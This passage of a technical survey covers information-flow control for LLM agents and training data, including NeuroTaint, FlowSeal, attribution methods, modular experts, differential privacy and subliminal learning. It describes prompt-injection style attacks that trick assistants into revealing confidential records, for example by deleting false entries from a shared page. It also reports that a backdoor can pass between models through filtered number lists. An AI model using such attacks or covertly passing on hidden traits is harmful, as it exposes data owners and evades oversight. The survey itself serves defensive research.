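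NeuroTaint examines the agent's logs after a run. For every sensitive call, such as sending an email, it finds the tagged texts that could have contributed and looks for signs that one of them did. It first searches the call for a unique code it attached to the text. If the code is missing, it compares the call with the text, first by wording and then by meaning. It checks both the whole text and short passages so that it doesn't miss one paragraph copied from a long web page.

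Even if these comparisons find nothing, the source may still have determined which tool the agent used. NeuroTaint then replaces the source with neutral text in the history and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. This resembles rerunning the agent without the secret, but the model only predicts what the agent would do.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a flow. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for their version of FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios each tracker flagged in some of the groups.

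| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by their version of FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source decides which action the agent takes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| The flow crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| The agent rewords the text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| No flow, ordinary cases | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but the texts are on similar topics | 14 | 14 | 9 |

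The comparison with FIDES is weak. It tests only a simplified version, a rule that raises an alarm when it recognises a path from a source to a sink, and omits the variables FIDES uses to keep data away from the model. The rule raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, well above the result for FIDES.

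NeuroTaint found most flows that left none of the source's text in the output, but it raised a false alarm in every case where the source and the output merely shared a topic. A company that used it to protect a merger plan could get alarms about its public statements on the same merger. Most of the benchmark's sources are texts from attackers, so NeuroTaint's accuracy on confidential records is uncertain. It also checks runs only after they finish, so it can report a leaked email but can't prevent the leak.

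### Checking confidential records before release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which checks the text before it leaves and is designed for personal assistants that hold other people's records. The paper also presents three new attacks that such assistants might not recognise as requests for information. In one, the attacker shares a page that mixes true and false statements about a patient and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the attacker can learn which statements are true from what remains on the page.

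In FlowSeal, each record has an owner and a list of people who may receive it. When the agent reads a record, code outside the model adds it to a list of records that may have influenced the agent. The same code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It lets text go to trusted recipients and blocks text to known bad ones. For anyone else, it gives the listed records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the attacker's messages, so the attacker can't use them to persuade it that a disclosure is routine work. The agent can also ask the owner for permission.

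The evaluation covered 105 scenarios, each run three times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. It compared FlowSeal with several defences, including a prompt that tells the agent to verify identities and wait for the owner's consent. The first three rows give the percentage of secret items leaked.

| | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks the agent to fill in part of a shared page | 52.2 | 0.5 |
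| The attacker asks the agent to delete false entries | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| The attacker splits the request between email and a shared page | 43.8 | 2.2 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7 | 72.4 |

In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7 per cent of the items from an agent that used another model for privacy advice, and none from an agent protected by FlowSeal.

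Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly classifies it as safe. Both security and usefulness therefore depend heavily on that model. When the researchers made it always answer "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, and when they made it always answer "safe", the first attack leaked 24.9 per cent of the items. The always-blocking version still had a measured leak rate of 1.3 per cent, although the theorem implies it should be zero. Either something bypassed the interceptor, or the language model that counted the leaks made mistakes.

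FlowSeal also prevented many authorised disclosures. When the owner was willing to give permission, the agent delivered 32.7 per cent of the requested items with FlowSeal, compared with 66.6 per cent with the consent prompt, mainly because it asked for permission less often with FlowSeal. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to extract a fact in several harmless-looking pieces, because the checker judges each message separately.

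### Where the model call needs a finer rule

FIDES needs a finer rule when the planning model has to read a secret, and for the isolated model's answers, which take the tags of everything that model read. It doesn't need one while the planning model only passes variables between tools, because the sealed rule then has no secret to spread. FIDES could use permissive propagation in both places where it needs a finer rule. Agents with long memories would benefit most, because one unnecessary tag can affect all their later work.

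The LLMbda calculus can prove its theorem without a finer rule, and adding one could invalidate the proof. The theorem relies on every response receiving the conversation's tag, so a rule that wrongly dropped even 1 per cent of the tags would replace noninterference with a statistical estimate. NeuroTaint and FlowSeal already use finer rules, based on comparing texts or asking another model. Reading the attention weights of the agent's own model could help with NeuroTaint's false alarms, which can occur because two texts on the same topic look alike even if the model never used one to write the other. It would not replace FlowSeal's check, which also has to recognise when a page reveals a record even though nothing new is written on it.

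## Following training data into weights and outputs

A company can keep a confidential file out of every prompt and still leak it if a developer trained the model on it. The model's weights then contain whatever it learned from the file, and the model uses those weights to answer every user.

Training repeats one step many times. The model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and for each example the software calculates a gradient, which shows how the prediction error would change with each weight. The software then averages the gradients and moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the average.

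Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0 and predicts w × x for an input x. One example in the batch is public and has the target 2, and the other is secret and has the target 6. Both have the input 1. If the error measure is half the squared error, each gradient is w minus the target. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

```
public gradient = 0 − 2 = −2
secret gradient = 0 − 6 = −6
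new w           = 0 − 0.1 × (−2 − 6) / 2 = 0.4
```

The new weight has the secret's tag because the secret's gradient was included in the sum. Suppose the next step uses only the public example. Its gradient is now 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, which depends on the weight and therefore on the secret. The table shows what would have happened with a different secret.

| | Secret target 6 | Secret target 10 |
|---|---|---|
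| Weight after step 1, with both examples | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Public gradient in step 2 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Weight after step 2, with the public example only | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Answer to the input 3 | 1.68 | 2.22 |

Each training step on public data reduces the difference between the two weights by a tenth. After 100 such steps, the difference is about 0.000005, but the yes-or-no tag has not changed. In a real model, almost every weight gets the tag in the first batch that contains the secret. From then on, every answer to every user carries the tags of all the training examples.

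A secret in a prompt has its own positions, with their own keys and values. A tracker can measure how much attention later positions give to those positions, or it can mask or delete them and run the model again. But no part of the weight 0.4 can be assigned to the secret in the training data, and targets of 1 and 7 would have produced the same weight. Repeating the calculation without that secret requires retraining the model.

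Developers therefore use substitutes for the tag. To compare them, suppose that a confidential memo in the training data contains the sentence "The Leeds plant will close in March", and the model outputs "Production in Leeds ends this spring" in reply to an outsider.

### Searching the training text

The most direct substitute is to look for the answer's words in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for a family of open models whose training text contains 4.6 trillion tokens. The software sorts every position in that text by the words that follow it, like entries in a dictionary. To look up part of an answer, it finds where that part would belong in the sorted list. The longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, so the software needs only one lookup for each starting position in the answer. Tracing an answer of about 458 tokens took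 4.46 seconds on average.

OLMoTrace then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those whose words are rarest in combination. This favours long matches, so it could discard a copied four-digit PIN.

A match does not prove a flow either. In one of the paper's examples, a model solves a competition problem, and a line of its arithmetic appears word for word in the training data. A model that can do arithmetic might have written the same line without seeing it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

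The search would miss the Leeds memo because the answer shares almost no wording with it. Even mechanical rewording makes a source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. The true source often no longer ranked first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

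### Estimating what each example did

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates this from the finished model. For a training example z and an answer z′, the score is

```
influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the error on the answer and the error on the example. The Hessian, H, describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights change.

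In the one-weight model, training on both examples until the weight settles gives w = 4, the mean of the two targets. At that weight, H is 1 and the secret's gradient is 4 − 6 = −2. The method divides this gradient by the number of examples and predicts that removing the secret would move the weight by −1, to 3, but the weight would actually move to 2. With n examples, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so for a thousand examples the error would be 0.1 per cent.

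The formula works much less well for large networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens, and that H is too large to invert, so every practical method relies on an approximation. Removing one example can also miss effects that several examples produce together, as with the password that appeared in two documents.

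In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution can find the source of a fact when the wording doesn't reveal it. They replaced names in the supporting texts, for example Microsoft with Google, to reduce the overlap in words. The table shows the percentage of supporting texts that each method ranked in its top 50. BM25 is a standard formula for searching by shared words, and EKFAC approximates H.

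| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 37.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Similarity of gradients, ignoring H | 49.3 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| Influence function with EKFAC | 46.5 | 48.5 | not tested |

Attribution beat word search, but on the largest model it was no better than comparing hidden states, which doesn't estimate cause. In a separate test of finding toxic training examples, the methods' scores fell sharply when the data also contained polite refusals of toxic requests, because the two kinds of text looked alike. A tracker could similarly confuse the Leeds memo with public news about other factory closures.

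Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test by training small models with and without the sentences that supported a fact. They kept only facts that the model knew when trained with those sentences but not when trained without them, then used influence functions to find the ten most influential sentences for each. At most 35 per cent of these stated the fact in one collection of texts, and at most 26 per cent did in Wikipedia. With one method, two thirds of the Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. Influence functions did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86 per cent of the top sentences contained the right construction.

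Other results are mixed too. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), influence estimates sometimes correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting training examples.

Attribution could in principle trace a paraphrase back to the Leeds memo, because it compares effects on the weights rather than wording. On this evidence, it would often miss the memo. Like AttnTrace, it also picks out some texts even when none of them mattered, so it can't determine whether an answer should keep a tag.

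### Testing for memorised text

A canary is a made-up secret that a developer plants in the training data to see whether the model memorises it. Suppose the canary is "the access code is 7305", with digits picked at random. After training, the developer ranks all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model finds them and calculates

```
exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the planted code)
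```

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits. A model that had learned nothing about the code would typically rank it near the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

A membership test similarly checks whether the model assigns a real document a higher probability than a model not trained on it would. An extraction test goes further and tries to make the model reproduce the document.

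In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) ran an extraction test on 10,000 mathematical documents. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a document, sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6 per cent for a model trained on the documents. It was still 0.1 per cent for a model trained without any mathematical data, because some openings have only one likely continuation. For a model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained on a small dataset, the rate was 60 per cent.

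These tests show whether a model has memorised something, which is useful to know before release, but not whether a particular answer used it. The canary and extraction tests also check for wording, so a model could pass both and still have learned that the Leeds plant is closing. A membership test might detect that the memo was in the training data, but it would give the same result whether or not the closure had ever appeared in the model's outputs.

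### Separate experts for separate readers

Exact tags become possible again if each class of data changes only its own part of the model. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) first define noninterference for training. They divide the data into security domains, such as one for each project, and give each user a list of permitted domains. Noninterference requires that if two training sets differ only in domains a user may not see, the resulting models give that user identical output probabilities for every prompt.

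Training one model for each possible list would satisfy the definition, but 50 domains would require about 10¹⁵ models. Tiwari and colleagues instead start with a model trained on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they train an adapter, a few small extra layers, only on that domain's data. When a user sends a prompt, a gate picks the most relevant permitted adapters, and the software combines their predictions. The answer gets the tags of the permitted domains and no others. Within a domain, the yes-or-no rule still applies, so an answer that uses the payroll adapter carries the tag of every payroll document.

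Like the adapters, the gate must be designed not to reveal forbidden data. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router learns from all the data, so its choices could reveal something about a forbidden domain even if it picked only permitted experts. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare the prompt only with permitted domains. Their faster gate can still leak information, because it first groups all the domains by content. A change in a forbidden domain could rearrange the groups and so change which permitted adapters the gate picks. The slower gate avoids this by comparing the prompt with each permitted domain separately.

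They tested the design on GPT-2, using 50 Reddit forums as the domains, and on a second model, using code repositories. The table shows how much perplexity fell compared with the public model.

| Training | Reddit | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, one domain permitted | 11.5% | – |
| Adapters, all domains permitted | 38% | 44–62%, depending on the language |
| One model trained on everything, without protection | 48% | about 75% |

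The protected model therefore kept most of the benefit for users with broad access. Answers took at most 1.9 per cent longer, but this required running three adapters at the same time on three graphics processors.

FlexOlmo applies the idea to larger models and to organisations that don't want to share their data. Each owner receives a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains a new expert, a full set of feed-forward blocks, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same public one, Shi and colleagues can combine the experts without joint training. Removing an expert removes the influence of the data it was trained on, so a system could enforce a user's permissions by removing the experts trained on data that user may not see.

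Adding seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller test with three added experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data without restrictions scored 51.5, but took twice as much computing to train. The seven-expert model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, so it takes considerably more computing to run than the public model.

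FlexOlmo gets its best scores with an optional step that adjusts all the experts' routing numbers together. After that step, removing an expert could leave routing numbers that still reflect that expert's data. A company that needs strict noninterference should skip this step, which lowers the average only to 51.3.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. Its method steers the hidden states of an ordinary model according to the user's permissions, and *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in a model's internal representations. Such interventions may stop the model from stating a secret, but the secret's data still shaped the shared weights, so every answer would still carry the secret's tag. This objection to strict separation is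 strongest for a model already trained on mixed data. Tiwari and Shi avoid the problem by sorting the data before training.

When facts change or only a few people are allowed to see them, it is often simpler to leave the documents out of training and retrieve them into an authorised user's prompt. Tiwari and colleagues consider training better for teaching a model a house style or a field's vocabulary.

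### Private training sets a limit without a tag

Differentially private training lets everyone use the same weights but limits how much any one example can change them. The usual method shortens every gradient that is over a fixed limit to that limit, then adds random noise to the sum. In the one-weight example, a limit of 2 turns the secret gradient into −2 whether the target is 6 or 10, so the new weight before noise is 0.2 for both targets. If the secret contributed nothing to the sum, the weight would be 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 in the sum moves the weight by about 0.1, which makes it hard to tell whether the secret contributed.

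The guarantee has the same form as in differentially private inference, but it applies to the weights, so it covers every answer the model gives. It also covers paraphrases, because it doesn't depend on how the model expresses what it learned. But it can't identify which answers used the secret.

Differential privacy's guarantee also weakens when several examples contain the same secret. At ε = 8 and δ = 0, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 3,000. With two copies of the memo, or one copy and a reworded version, the limit rises to about 8.9 million. Protecting a whole domain of thousands of documents this way would need so much noise that the model would learn little from them.

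Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which private training of GPT-2 at ε = 8 reduced accuracy by 1 to 40 per cent. Those results are from 2023 or earlier and concern a small model, so they are only a rough guide to the loss of accuracy today. Tiwari and colleagues recommend private training when there are millions of domains, such as one per user, because separate adapters would be too expensive. The two methods can also be combined. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their FlexOlmo experts privately, since anyone who receives an expert's weights can try to extract text from them.

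### A preference for cats, passed on in numbers

Developers often train one model on text written by another. If the first model has read confidential records, the yes-or-no rule tags everything that model wrote, and then the weights of the second model. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a good reason to keep the tag even if a search of the text finds no confidential content.

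In the standard experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers train a student model on the outputs that contain only numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used 25,800 such lists. One student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, although the word never appeared in this training. Another student, trained on the same lists in a different way, did so 3 per cent of the time.

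The two students differed in how freely training could change their weights. The first had an adapter of rank 1, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, while the second could change all its weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when all the weights could change. They concluded that the effect was a by-product of such adapters. Feng and colleagues adjusted the step size separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. They also produced transfer in high-rank adapters by penalising large changes to the weights, and in fully trained students by using far more data. They reported the step size that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how strong transfer can be more than how strong it usually is.

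Transfer also depends on the models and the prompt. It is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between different models, but Feng and colleagues found such transfer weak. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent under one that called it Qwen. A developer who tested the student only with the second prompt would have missed the preference for wolves.

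*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that some skills, and a backdoor (a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off), can pass between models in this way. The experiments show that a text can carry an influence from a prompt even when a strict filter finds no trace of it. A tracker trained to recognise visible reach would probably miss it too and drop the tag from the numbers. The experiments did not pass on a password or any other particular fact, so they don't show that lists of numbers leak access keys.

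Feng and colleagues also studied a version called logit-linear selection, in which the teacher scores pairs of answers from an existing dataset instead of writing text. Each score measures how much a hidden instruction would increase the teacher's preference for the better answer in the pair, and the student trains on the highest-scoring pairs. Every pair existed before anyone wrote the instruction, so there is nothing for a filter to remove. The instruction affects only which pairs the student sees. This is an implicit flow, and a tracker has to tag the selection as well as the text to catch it.
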